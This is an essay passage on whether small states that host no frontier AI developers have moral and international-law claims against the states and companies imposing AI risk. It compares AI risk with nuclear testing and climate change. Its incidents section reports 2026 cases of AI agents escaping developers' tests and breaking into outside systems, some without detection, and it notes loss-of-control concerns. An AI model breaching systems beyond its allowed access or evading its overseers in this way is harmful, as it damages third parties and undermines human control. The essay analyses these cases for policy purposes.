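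Philosophers also disagree about what would make a risk wrong if it never led to an injury. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk takes away options that would otherwise have been safe, whether or not the victim is injured or distressed. Someone who hides a trap in a park deprives everyone of a safe walk there, even if nobody steps in it. Rowe replies in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that a bare probability cannot interfere with anyone's interests, so it cannot harm them.

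If Rowe is right, an exposed state cannot say that AI developers have already harmed it just by risking its future. It can still say that they have treated it unfairly, as most people would say the man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend has treated his friend unfairly. That claim has to rest on who agreed to the risk and who gains from it.

Consent would make it acceptable to impose a risk, but if everyone had to consent, any one person could veto a power station. Hansson instead proposes that people may impose risks on one another as part of a fair exchange, as drivers do. By that standard, a country could have a complaint about a fairly small risk if it gained nothing in return, but would have none about a larger risk if it gained a good deal and could impose similar risks on others.

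Compensation works less well for AI than for most dangers. Nozick considered allowing risky acts if the risk-takers paid the people they injured, or paid everyone they exposed. Paying the injured works for a dented car, but after human extinction there would be nobody to pay. Developers could pay exposed countries in advance, perhaps with a share of their revenue. The Marshallese settlement of 1986 shows why this is difficult, because the weaker side had to price a danger while the stronger side held the information about it.

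### Incidents that have already crossed borders

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In 2026 several of them got out of their developers' tests and broke into other organisations' computers. In the worst known case, agents from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

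Australia provides the clearest example of one country's AI developer affecting another country's government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached public and restricted files connected with a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about this on 10 September (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*). The company said that the exposed material consisted of aggregate data and file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still objected to the breach and to the delay in disclosing it (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*).

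Other cases were milder. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues describe a failed attempt to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. They found no instance in their data of agents obtaining anything that was not already public. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about its models' behaviour by late September. In some of these cases, agents posted material on other people's websites, which the owners then had to clean up.

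Nobody died in any of these incidents, and the Australian breach was far less serious than fallout on an inhabited atoll. The incidents matter more because they show how little the affected organisations knew. Anthropic, another American developer, found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Two of the three said they had not detected the intrusion (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Australia learned of its own breach from the company responsible, about three months late. An exposed government therefore depends on developers for much of the evidence against those developers, as the Marshallese depended on American files.

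That dependence is not complete. Cable and colleagues, working with the research lab Transluce, found their cases in public records of web activity, including a Portuguese web archive. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce also found activity it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. A government would have to establish whether such activity came from OpenAI before making a complaint.

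The scientific panel on AI set up by the UN General Assembly, with 40 independent experts from all regions, examined the OpenAI case in September 2026. In its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel notes that AI failures can cross national borders and that no single country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

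The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, nor did it treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. Exposed states can cite this careful position from an authoritative source that large states helped create, but it supports only the claim that the danger is plausible and international, not the much stronger claim that catastrophe is probable.

### What a probability means for 42,000 people

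Experts who estimate the chance of a catastrophe disagree widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites forecasts of when AI will outperform people from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents to that survey also gave a median chance of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%.

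Nobody can check these figures against past extinctions, and AI has advanced a long way since the respondents gave them. Still, they allow a rough calculation. Take a country of 42,000 people, about the size of the Marshall Islands, and suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone:

0.05 × 42,000 = 2,100 expected deaths

At the superforecasters' 0.38% the result is about 160, and at 10% it is 4,200. (The survey's 5% also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, so it would overstate deaths.)

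The 2,100 expected deaths far exceed the roughly 170 cancers that American researchers expect from nuclear fallout in the Marshall Islands, but this doesn't show that anyone has done something wrong. A 5% chance of a fatal asteroid strike would give the same figure. The calculation also gives about 17 million expected deaths for the United States, so it mostly measures a country's population.

The figure of 2,100 expected deaths also leaves out AI's benefits. If AI improved medical care enough to prevent 50 deaths a year in the small country, it would save 2,100 people over 42 years, and a fair assessment would have to count them. The figure also doesn't show what any one developer is responsible for. A company that raised the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 5.1% would have added 42 expected deaths, but it could argue that a competitor would have added them anyway.

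The figure of 2,100 expected deaths understates the danger in one respect. It averages two possible outcomes, one in which nobody dies in such a catastrophe and one in which all 42,000 people die and their language and state disappear with them. Most people would consider this risk worse than the same expected number of deaths spread across many countries that survive.

Whether AI risk exceeds the British safety limit also depends on which forecast is right. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the specialists' 3% comes to about one in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about one in 20,000 a year, about half the limit. A government that accuses developers of exposing its people to an intolerable risk is therefore taking the specialists' side in a dispute between forecasters. It would do better to argue that no company should settle that dispute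 alone.

### Seven points of comparison

| | Nuclear testing | Greenhouse gas emissions | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable agent | One government for each test | Every country, in very different amounts | A few companies and the states that regulate them |
| Visible victims | Islanders with burns and thyroid disease | People losing land, homes and crops | Mainly organisations, so far with limited damage |
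| Certainty of harm | Proven for the population, rarely for one patient | Proven and growing | Proven for small incidents, disputed for catastrophe |
| Consent | The islanders objected and the tests continued | States negotiate, but cannot compel large emitters | Most states have no say before a developer trains or releases a model |
| Share of benefits | Almost none for the islanders | Some, through fuel, trade and tourism | Possibly large for users, while most profits go elsewhere |
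| Unequal exposure | Extreme | High for atolls | Slight for extinction, perhaps high for cyberattacks |
| Reversibility | Contamination lasts for decades or longer | Warming can last for centuries | People can repair most damage so far, but a lasting loss of control would be permanent |

AI looks most like nuclear testing in the first row. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so it is much easier to identify who is creating the danger than it is with carbon dioxide. The language companies use about the incidents can hide this. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the managers who designed the tests. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) makes a similar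 complaint about the UN panel.

Their complaint about the panel seems somewhat unfair, since the panel's press release names neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But they are right that a developer is still responsible when its software does something unexpected. A company that runs agents it cannot reliably control is choosing to impose that uncertainty on others. An exposed state can accept the panel's technical account and still hold both the company and the government that regulates it responsible.

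Responsibility is harder to divide when developers are racing one another. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could start a war or end with humans losing control of AI, and that competition encourages carelessness about safety. Each side can blame the other for its own haste, much as large emitters blame one another for their emissions. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the excuse is less convincing when Americans use it.

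The difference in reversibility is the best reason to act before the evidence is complete. A government can stop testing bombs and fence off a crater, and a company can patch a hacked server, but if people permanently lost control of much more capable AI, they could not correct the mistake. This does not make losing control more likely, but it weakens the usual advice to wait for more evidence and adjust later.

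The case for AI is plainly weaker than those for nuclear weapons and climate change on victims and certainty. Comparing exposure also raises doubts about whether small islands have any particular complaint.

### An islander and a Californian

Fallout landed on Rongelap rather than Washington, and the sea will cover Tuvalu long before it covers most of China. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, might kill everyone, so a developer can reasonably ask why an islander has a better complaint than the developer's neighbour in San Francisco. Even the smaller incidents affected the developers' home country. Huamani and Burke describe OpenAI agents using American government websites in unexpected ways, including two that belong to the financial regulator.

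Campaigners have generally presented the danger from AI as one everybody shares. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open appeal for an international agreement, refers to "universally unacceptable risks". This language may attract more signatures than an accusation would, but it gives small states no special role.

They could point out that some AI risks are shared less equally than extinction. In November 2022 a ransomware attack, which had nothing to do with AI, disabled much of Vanuatu's government network for weeks, and officials went back to pen and paper. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes anxiety among middle powers about what new models mean for their security, and those countries have far more specialists than Vanuatu. AI-assisted attacks would plausibly hurt small states more, but nobody has shown by how much, and the argument does not apply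 to extinction, the largest danger.

The better answer is that the Californian has more power over the decision. The Californian can vote for the government that regulates OpenAI, lobby it and sue in its courts. Nguyen and colleagues list official inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, including California and Florida. All of them answer to American voters. Kiribati has no comparable official with the power to demand documents from a company in San Francisco, and its citizens cannot remove an American president who decides that the risk is worth taking.

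On this view, having no vote over the risk may be the special claim. Two people who face the same probability of death can have different complaints if one belongs to the public that permits the danger and the other has no part in the decision. Maheshwari and Nyholm's account of domination fits this view well, since the islander cannot avoid the risk or effectively contest it. The islander's country also cannot impose a comparable risk in return, so there is no fair exchange of risks in Hansson's sense.

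Two things limit the claim. First, one vote among more than 150 million gives a Californian very little control, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government, so they may have as strong a complaint as any islander. Second, about four in five people live outside both the United States and China, so Norway can make the claim as well as Tuvalu can, and small islands could at most lead the states making it. Sharing the claim may help the islands find allies, but it would not give them the moral authority they have on rising seas.

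Governments also make many decisions that affect foreigners without consulting them. American interest rates affect people throughout the Pacific, and hardly anyone thinks that Palau should have a vote on them. The claim therefore has much force only when the harm is serious and hard to reverse. Even then, it shows only that people who had no say are entitled to one, perhaps through advance notice, access to safety evidence or a part in setting rules. It does not show that development must stop, because a fair process might decide to continue.

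### Wanting the benefits

Poorer countries may want better access to AI more than they want limits on it. A clinic without enough doctors could gain more from a good medical model than a rich hospital would. In the 2026 vote on the climate opinion, several African states abstained over the lack of finance. A campaign that seemed to tell poor countries to do without AI could lose their support in the same way.

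People can want the benefits of a technology without accepting every risk its makers take. Patients want new medicines and still expect the manufacturer to test them safely. A small state could welcome existing models and ask for limits only on models whose developers cannot show they can control them. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* itself begins by recognising AI's potential to improve people's lives.

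This separation has a drawback, however, because the models that worry safety researchers most may also be the best at finding treatments, and delaying them could lead to deaths in the countries that asked for the delay. A government that uses AI throughout its schools and hospitals will also find it harder to claim that it gains nothing from the risk. Under Hansson's test, it would have to argue that the whole arrangement does not work to its people's advantage, which might be false for some countries. Each government has to make this judgement for itself, which is another reason to give it a part in the decision.

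### A danger with few witnesses

Lijon Eknilang could tell the judges in The Hague what the Bravo test had done to the women of Rongelap. No one can yet give comparable testimony about losing control of AI. An official whose statistics portal let in an intruder will not move foreign voters as a survivor can. If Genovese is right that weak states gain power when people in strong countries care about justice for them, the lack of such testimony is a serious political weakness.

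*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the number of users affected by AI safety incidents worldwide in the millions, so many people may have complaints. But these users chose to use a product, and many of their complaints concern bad advice or abuse by other people. Their testimony would support consumer protection much better than limits on frontier AI.

Exposed states can call other witnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own models breaking into outside systems, which the companies cannot easily dismiss as foreign alarmism. Engineers who build the models can explain what they failed to foresee.

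A complaint about risk also does not logically require an injured person. The duty to prevent cross-border harm applies before the harm occurs, and a rule that required victims first would be useless against an event that might leave no survivors. But the shortage of victims is some evidence about the danger. Exposed states should lower their estimate of the risk if AI agents continue for years to cause only minor damage while becoming much more capable, and raise it if the damage grows with the agents' abilities. In the second case, they will probably also have victims who can testify.

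## Bringing a legal claim about AI: existing duties and a possible question for the Court

No worldwide treaty specifies what a government must do about a company that builds frontier AI on its territory. A non-developer state bringing a legal claim would therefore have to rely on rules that diplomats and judges developed for other dangers. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that those rules already oblige states to regulate AI.

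Their argument starts with the right to life. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, a government must not kill people arbitrarily and must protect them from others. Human rights law places no direct duties on companies, so the claim rests on the government's duty to protect. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, extends that duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including those that never lead to a death.

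Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. Druzin and colleagues respond by invoking the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues consider this a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk. They also hold that a government must protect people abroad from dangers that arise on its territory. If they are right on every point, the United States must license and supervise its AI developers to protect people in other countries, such as Kiribati, as well as its own.

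### The right to life, at home and abroad

Courts have required governments to regulate dangerous activities before, but usually on stronger evidence than is available for AI. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had failed to protect people living beside a rubbish tip after a methane explosion killed 39 of them. An expert report had warned of the danger two years before the explosion. When the threat is to particular individuals, the same court asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk, which would be hard to show for a loss of control over AI.

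Druzin and colleagues argue that a threat need not be imminent, citing the Human Rights Committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia. The Committee did consider harm expected 10 to 15 years ahead. But the islanders won on other rights and lost on the right to life, partly because the Committee thought Australia still had time to protect them. A developer state could likewise argue that it still has time to prevent an AI catastrophe that may be years away. That argument would be less convincing for AI because, as Druzin and colleagues point out, people may get only one chance to prevent a loss of control.

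The claim that governments owe this protection to foreigners is the most doubtful. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage that activities on its territory cause to people elsewhere. The European Court refused to go that far in 2024, when it dismissed a complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over greenhouse gas emissions. The United States has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside its territory, and China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The right to life therefore gives people living in the United States a better argument against the US government than it gives people living in island states.

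### Does a rule about pollution cover software?

The duty to prevent cross-border harm exists to protect other states, so it avoids that problem. But lawyers developed it mainly for smoke, dirty rivers and similar damage. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing such harm and limited them to activities that cause it "through their physical consequences". An AI agent that reads a health department's files has no physical consequences, while one that shut down a power grid would, though a developer state could object that only data had crossed the border.

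An older case offers a way round this. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The rule isn't limited to pollution, but the state must have known about the acts. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models, so the American government could hardly claim ignorance if it happened again.

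Governments disagree about whether the 1949 rule binds them online. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for cyberattacks, but Britain and the United States, which both host frontier developers, have said that state practice does not yet support a binding one. According to an essay on Just Security, an American website about law and security, most international rules are flexible enough to cover new technology. The essay notes that the Court has applied the limits on force and the law of armed conflict to all weapons, whatever technology they use. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* reports that the UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. That still leaves open which rules apply to a civilian model and what they require.

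The case for extending the duty to software is good where people die or infrastructure fails, but weak where only data is damaged. A careful claimant would also invoke the right to life, since software can clearly threaten lives.

### A small chance of an enormous harm

A claim does not fail just because the harm is unlikely. The Commission's 2001 articles include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" among the risks that states must prevent, and under the climate opinion, likelihood and severity are weighed together. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction could therefore be enough, if judges accepted it.

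They would need a reason to accept it, because otherwise anyone could block an activity by imagining a vast harm. The law of the sea tribunal has asked for "plausible indications of potential risks", and the climate opinion adopts that test. The break-ins are such an indication, although they are much better evidence of further break-ins than of extinction. Official warnings also make it harder for a government to say that it could not have foreseen the danger. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026) reports one from September. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from the heads of technology companies demand urgent international legal efforts. A developer's home government will find warnings from company heads particularly hard to dismiss.

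Druzin and colleagues want precaution to make up for the missing evidence, though they acknowledge that lawyers dispute its legal status. A World Trade Organization panel said in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule of international law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. The climate opinion did not recognise it as a free-standing rule either. Shrivastava (2025), an international lawyer, notes that the judges spent only one substantial paragraph on how states should exercise precaution, and treated precaution as a guide to applying other rules. It probably cannot create a duty to regulate AI, though it can make an existing duty stricter.

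It also requires only cost-effective measures. The legal scholar John McGinnis objects to regulating AI for existential risk, arguing that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about whether the risk exists. In reply, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who favours a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. But Sunstein wants regulators to choose the cheapest means that work, so his view supports licences and inspections more readily than a halt to development.

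A weaker form of precaution permits a government to act without obliging it to. In a 2001 asbestos case, the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that a government protecting health may rely on a respected minority of scientists. A small country that banned a foreign AI product could cite that ruling if its trading partners complained, but the ban would not stop developers abroad from training more dangerous models.

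### The geoengineering test

The debate over geoengineering, or large-scale deliberate interference with the climate, shows how far lawyers can stretch the climate opinion. Some proposals involve spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which could cool the planet but also disrupt weather patterns. More than a dozen states and organisations raised geoengineering before the Court. Vanuatu and the African Union argued that it could itself breach the duty of due diligence, while Russia and Kuwait suggested that some forms might be legitimate.

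Neither the Court's opinion nor the judges' separate opinions mention geoengineering. Shrivastava still finds a warning in the Court's statement that it expects states to use technologies that pose further risks "with prudence and caution". The law of the sea tribunal had been more direct, holding that geoengineering at sea would break the law of the sea convention if it turned one type of pollution into another.

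The judges wrote the sentence about prudence while discussing technology for preventing climate harm, although a campaigner could still quote it against AI developers. They declined to apply their general statements to a technology designed to alter the climate, even after many governments had raised it, so nobody can reasonably claim that they decided anything about AI. The opinion does plainly cover greenhouse gases from power stations that supply AI data centres, but cutting those emissions would not make a model any easier to control.

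The opinion's account of due diligence may also come to apply to AI through the International Law Commission. *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026) describes how the Commission has already used the opinion in new work on due diligence and on reparations. If the Commission describes due diligence as a standard for every field, and governments accept this, the objection about software will be much weaker.

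### How a state would proceed

A government could begin with a diplomatic note to the state where the developer is based. The note would name the company, the incident and the legal duty involved, and ask for safety evidence and consultations. Sending it costs almost nothing and would create a record of a dispute, which the Marshall Islands lacked. A lawsuit against the United States or China would probably not proceed, because neither accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

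Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights bodies because many of them can already hear complaints. But the United States has not accepted the Human Rights Committee's procedure for individual complaints. Caribbean countries could instead ask the Inter-American Court for an advisory opinion, which any member of the Organization of American States may do without first winning a vote.

A request to the International Court of Justice would have the widest reach, but as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that any government had proposed one on AI. Leaders had instead made political appeals. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination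 but said the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

### Two ways to word the question

A broad question might read:

> What are the obligations of States under international law to protect present and future generations from the risks of artificial intelligence, and what are the legal consequences for States that breach them?

A narrow one might read:

> Having particular regard to the duty of due diligence and the right to life, what must a State do to assess, supervise and give notice of the development and use of AI systems by companies within its jurisdiction, where those systems could cause severe harm in other States if their developers lost control of them?

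Both wordings are about what states must do. They avoid the question of whether building frontier AI is lawful, because the 1994 question about nuclear weapons showed how easily judges can split over the hardest case.

The broad version would attract more sponsors. Governments worried about jobs, disinformation or autonomous weapons could all see their concerns in it, and poorer countries could use the hearings to argue for access to the technology. But it would probably get a vague answer. Papadaki shows how the Court's broad reading of the climate question led it away from the responsibility of particular groups of states, and Judge Yusuf thought his colleagues had in effect rewritten the Assembly's question. On a subject as wide as AI, the judges might conclude little more than that states should cooperate and balance risks against benefits. The phrase about legal consequences would also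 alarm governments that fear having to pay compensation.

The narrow version of the question could produce a list of steps that officials could check, but it has its own risks. Only a few states host such companies, and they would recognise themselves in the question and lobby hard against it. Because it concentrates on one kind of harm, the judges might rule explicitly that the duty does not cover software, which would leave exposed states worse off than before they asked. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital. The Court would probably not address compensation, since the question does not ask about it.

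For a state that mainly wants limits on frontier AI, the narrow wording is the better choice. The state could make it safer by copying the long list of legal sources in Vanuatu's climate question, so that judges who doubted one duty could rely on another.

### The votes it would need

The General Assembly can normally request an advisory opinion by a simple majority, but opponents might argue that a request about AI needs two-thirds because AI is a matter of international peace and security. They could cite the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024), which describes even climate change as having implications for peace and security. The sponsors would have the stronger argument, because the two-thirds rule applies to recommendations on peace and security and a request for an opinion is not a recommendation. The 1994 nuclear request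 also went ahead without a two-thirds majority. The Assembly could still choose, by a simple majority, to require one.

The table shows how the target changes under two assumed turnouts.

| | Few abstentions | Many abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Members taking part | 180 | 160 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 80 |
| Members voting yes or no | 150 | 80 |
| Yes votes for a simple majority | 76 | 41 |
| Yes votes for two-thirds | 100 | 54 |

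If 80 members abstained, the 37 UN members in the Alliance of Small Island States would be only four votes short of a simple majority. They would be unlikely to vote as a bloc, however, since one of them is Singapore, whose interests in AI differ greatly from Tuvalu's. A request that passed with 41 votes would also look weak. Judges notice how broadly a request is supported, as they did in the climate case, so the sponsors would do better to aim for at least 100 votes under either rule.

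### Obstacles in The Hague

The first problem would be the scientific evidence. In the climate case, the common evidence was the reports of the IPCC, which had completed six full assessments and whose summaries governments approve line by line. The Court also used the World Health Organization's finding that climate change may be this century's greatest threat to global health (Le Moli, 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*). Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud see a growing reliance on scientific authority across international law (2026, *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*). The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate to assess and synthesise existing research, according to another essay on Just Security, but it has not quantified the danger. The sponsors could first ask it to report on which precautions are available and how well they work, because experts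 may agree on that sooner than on the probability of extinction.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The climate opinion came almost 28 months after the Assembly's request. If a case about AI took as long, the first written statements would describe models no longer considered advanced when the judges ruled. This is a reason to ask about lasting procedures, such as assessment and notice, and to avoid naming particular systems.

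Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the climate opinion held that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies. Deciding which state is responsible is harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model whose weights anyone can download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company that deployed it is the more obvious one to hold liable, and the American supplier's legal obligations are unsettled. The narrow question largely avoids this problem by focusing on the developer's home state.

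Companies would also hold most of the evidence, and the Court cannot compel them to hand it over. In New Zealand's 1995 case against France, Judge Weeramantry argued in dissent that the side creating a danger should have to prove its activity is safe, since it often has the relevant information. In 2010 the Court declined to use the precautionary principle to reverse the burden of proof in this way. Its 1949 judgment against Albania is more helpful to claimants, because it let a state rely more freely on indirect evidence when the other state had exclusive control of the place where the facts occurred. Judges might treat a secretive AI laboratory similarly, though they have never had to decide that question.

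An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog about international law, describes AI governance as a patchwork of national rules and voluntary company commitments. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds its parties and requires them to assess whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk. The Court would therefore have no equivalent of the Paris Agreement from which to draw detailed duties. The lack of such a treaty also has an advantage, because no large developer state could argue, as Saudi Arabia did about the climate, that special treaties had replaced the general law.

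The most serious danger is that the Court might permit more than it forbids. Its predecessor held in 1927 that states are generally free to act unless a rule forbids it. In 1996 the Court found no complete ban on nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states have cited that finding ever since. If the judges wrote that no rule prohibits developing frontier AI, or that voluntary tests satisfy due diligence, developers would quote them in later negotiations. Even a favourable opinion would require only reasonable care, which might not prevent a catastrophe. A state that considers some systems too dangerous to build would need a new treaty to ban them.

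## What states without frontier developers have done about AI so far

At the UN, governments have sought binding limits on AI mainly for weapons. For frontier models built by civilian companies, they have so far issued declarations and created forums for discussion. States without a frontier developer led much of this work. The leading states seldom argued that others were putting them in danger, and few were Pacific islands.

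### Human control of nuclear weapons

Kiribati has done more on AI at the UN than most Pacific states. In October 2025 it joined Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Malta and Mexico in proposing a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems a government uses to detect an attack and order a launch. All six had joined the nuclear ban treaty, and Kiribati and Kazakhstan both have former nuclear test sites. Mexico seems to have taken the lead, since it spoke for the text in committee and is the only sponsor named in NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025).

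The sponsors' argument was largely technical. Passages quoted in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?*, an opinion piece, warn that AI could leave leaders less time to decide, be exploited by intruders, and produce false information that looks sound. Any of these might lead to an unintended launch. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). It adopted two other resolutions on military AI the same day.

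| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Pacific islands among the main sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Kiribati |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Kiribati, Tonga |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | None |

Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed all three resolutions. The general resolution arranged informal discussions in Geneva, and the one on autonomous weapons encouraged more talks. The nuclear resolution made a demand of particular governments, and it had much less support. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that the United States, Britain, France and Russia had requested votes on the text or parts of it. The Assembly kept two disputed paragraphs in separate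 votes, with 104 states in favour of each.

Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution even though they had already endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted in CounterPunch, the resolution tried to extend such commitments to the whole system around the decision. A government can promise that a president will order any launch and still want AI to sort the radar data that the president relies on. This difference probably explains some of the opposition, but not why at least 41 states without nuclear weapons abstained. Many of them may have been following a nuclear-armed ally.

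Kiribati and Kazakhstan could have said that they had lived with other countries' nuclear risks. The warnings in the AI resolution do not depend on that history, since an accidental nuclear war would threaten Moscow as well as Kiribati. In the same session, the two governments spoke jointly for a second resolution, on a meeting about helping victims of nuclear weapons and cleaning up contaminated land. It passed by 170 votes to 4, with 52 more supporters than the AI resolution. That gap is poor evidence that governments respond more to past harm than to future risk, because the second resolution only settled the arrangements for a meeting.

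### Autonomous weapons

Small states have come closer to the argument about imposed risk when discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The first recorded use of such weapons was probably in Libya in 2020. Bhila (2024) argues in *Strained missions* that they are likely to hurt small states in the Global South more than military powers, because small states have no systems to detect or defend against them. Small states' own proposals have warned that armed groups could acquire these weapons. If Bhila is right, the people most exposed live mainly in countries that do not make the weapons, much as the people most exposed to American nuclear tests lived in the Marshall Islands.

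Caribbean islands organised earlier than Pacific ones. In February 2023 Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. That September the Caribbean Community, a regional bloc of mostly small islands, adopted its own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago. Austria has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on these weapons every year since. The United States supported the resolution in 2024 and opposed it in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes the change partly to the new American administration.

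The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 parties, including Nauru, that wanted to move towards negotiations. Kiribati, which is not a party, endorsed the statement as an observer.

The parties' review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that they should, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporting governments halfway through the week. One opponent was enough to block the proposal in Geneva, whereas 98 votes in the General Assembly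 would meet even the two-thirds rule against as many as 49 opponents.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers out. An observer such as Kiribati would have been excluded from the formal sessions. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats also told reporters that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye resisted binding rules.

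Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the final night of the talks. At around two in the morning, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. The parties announced their agreement an hour later, on 21 November. A group of government experts will report back in 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the result will be binding.

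The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome of the talks on autonomous weapons a significant step forward in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, thinks the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move to binding rules. That is hard to dispute, because the parties must agree on the instrument by consensus. A Brazilian diplomat said that supporters of a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The same fear weakens small islands in the climate talks.

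### Frontier models: a dialogue and two declarations

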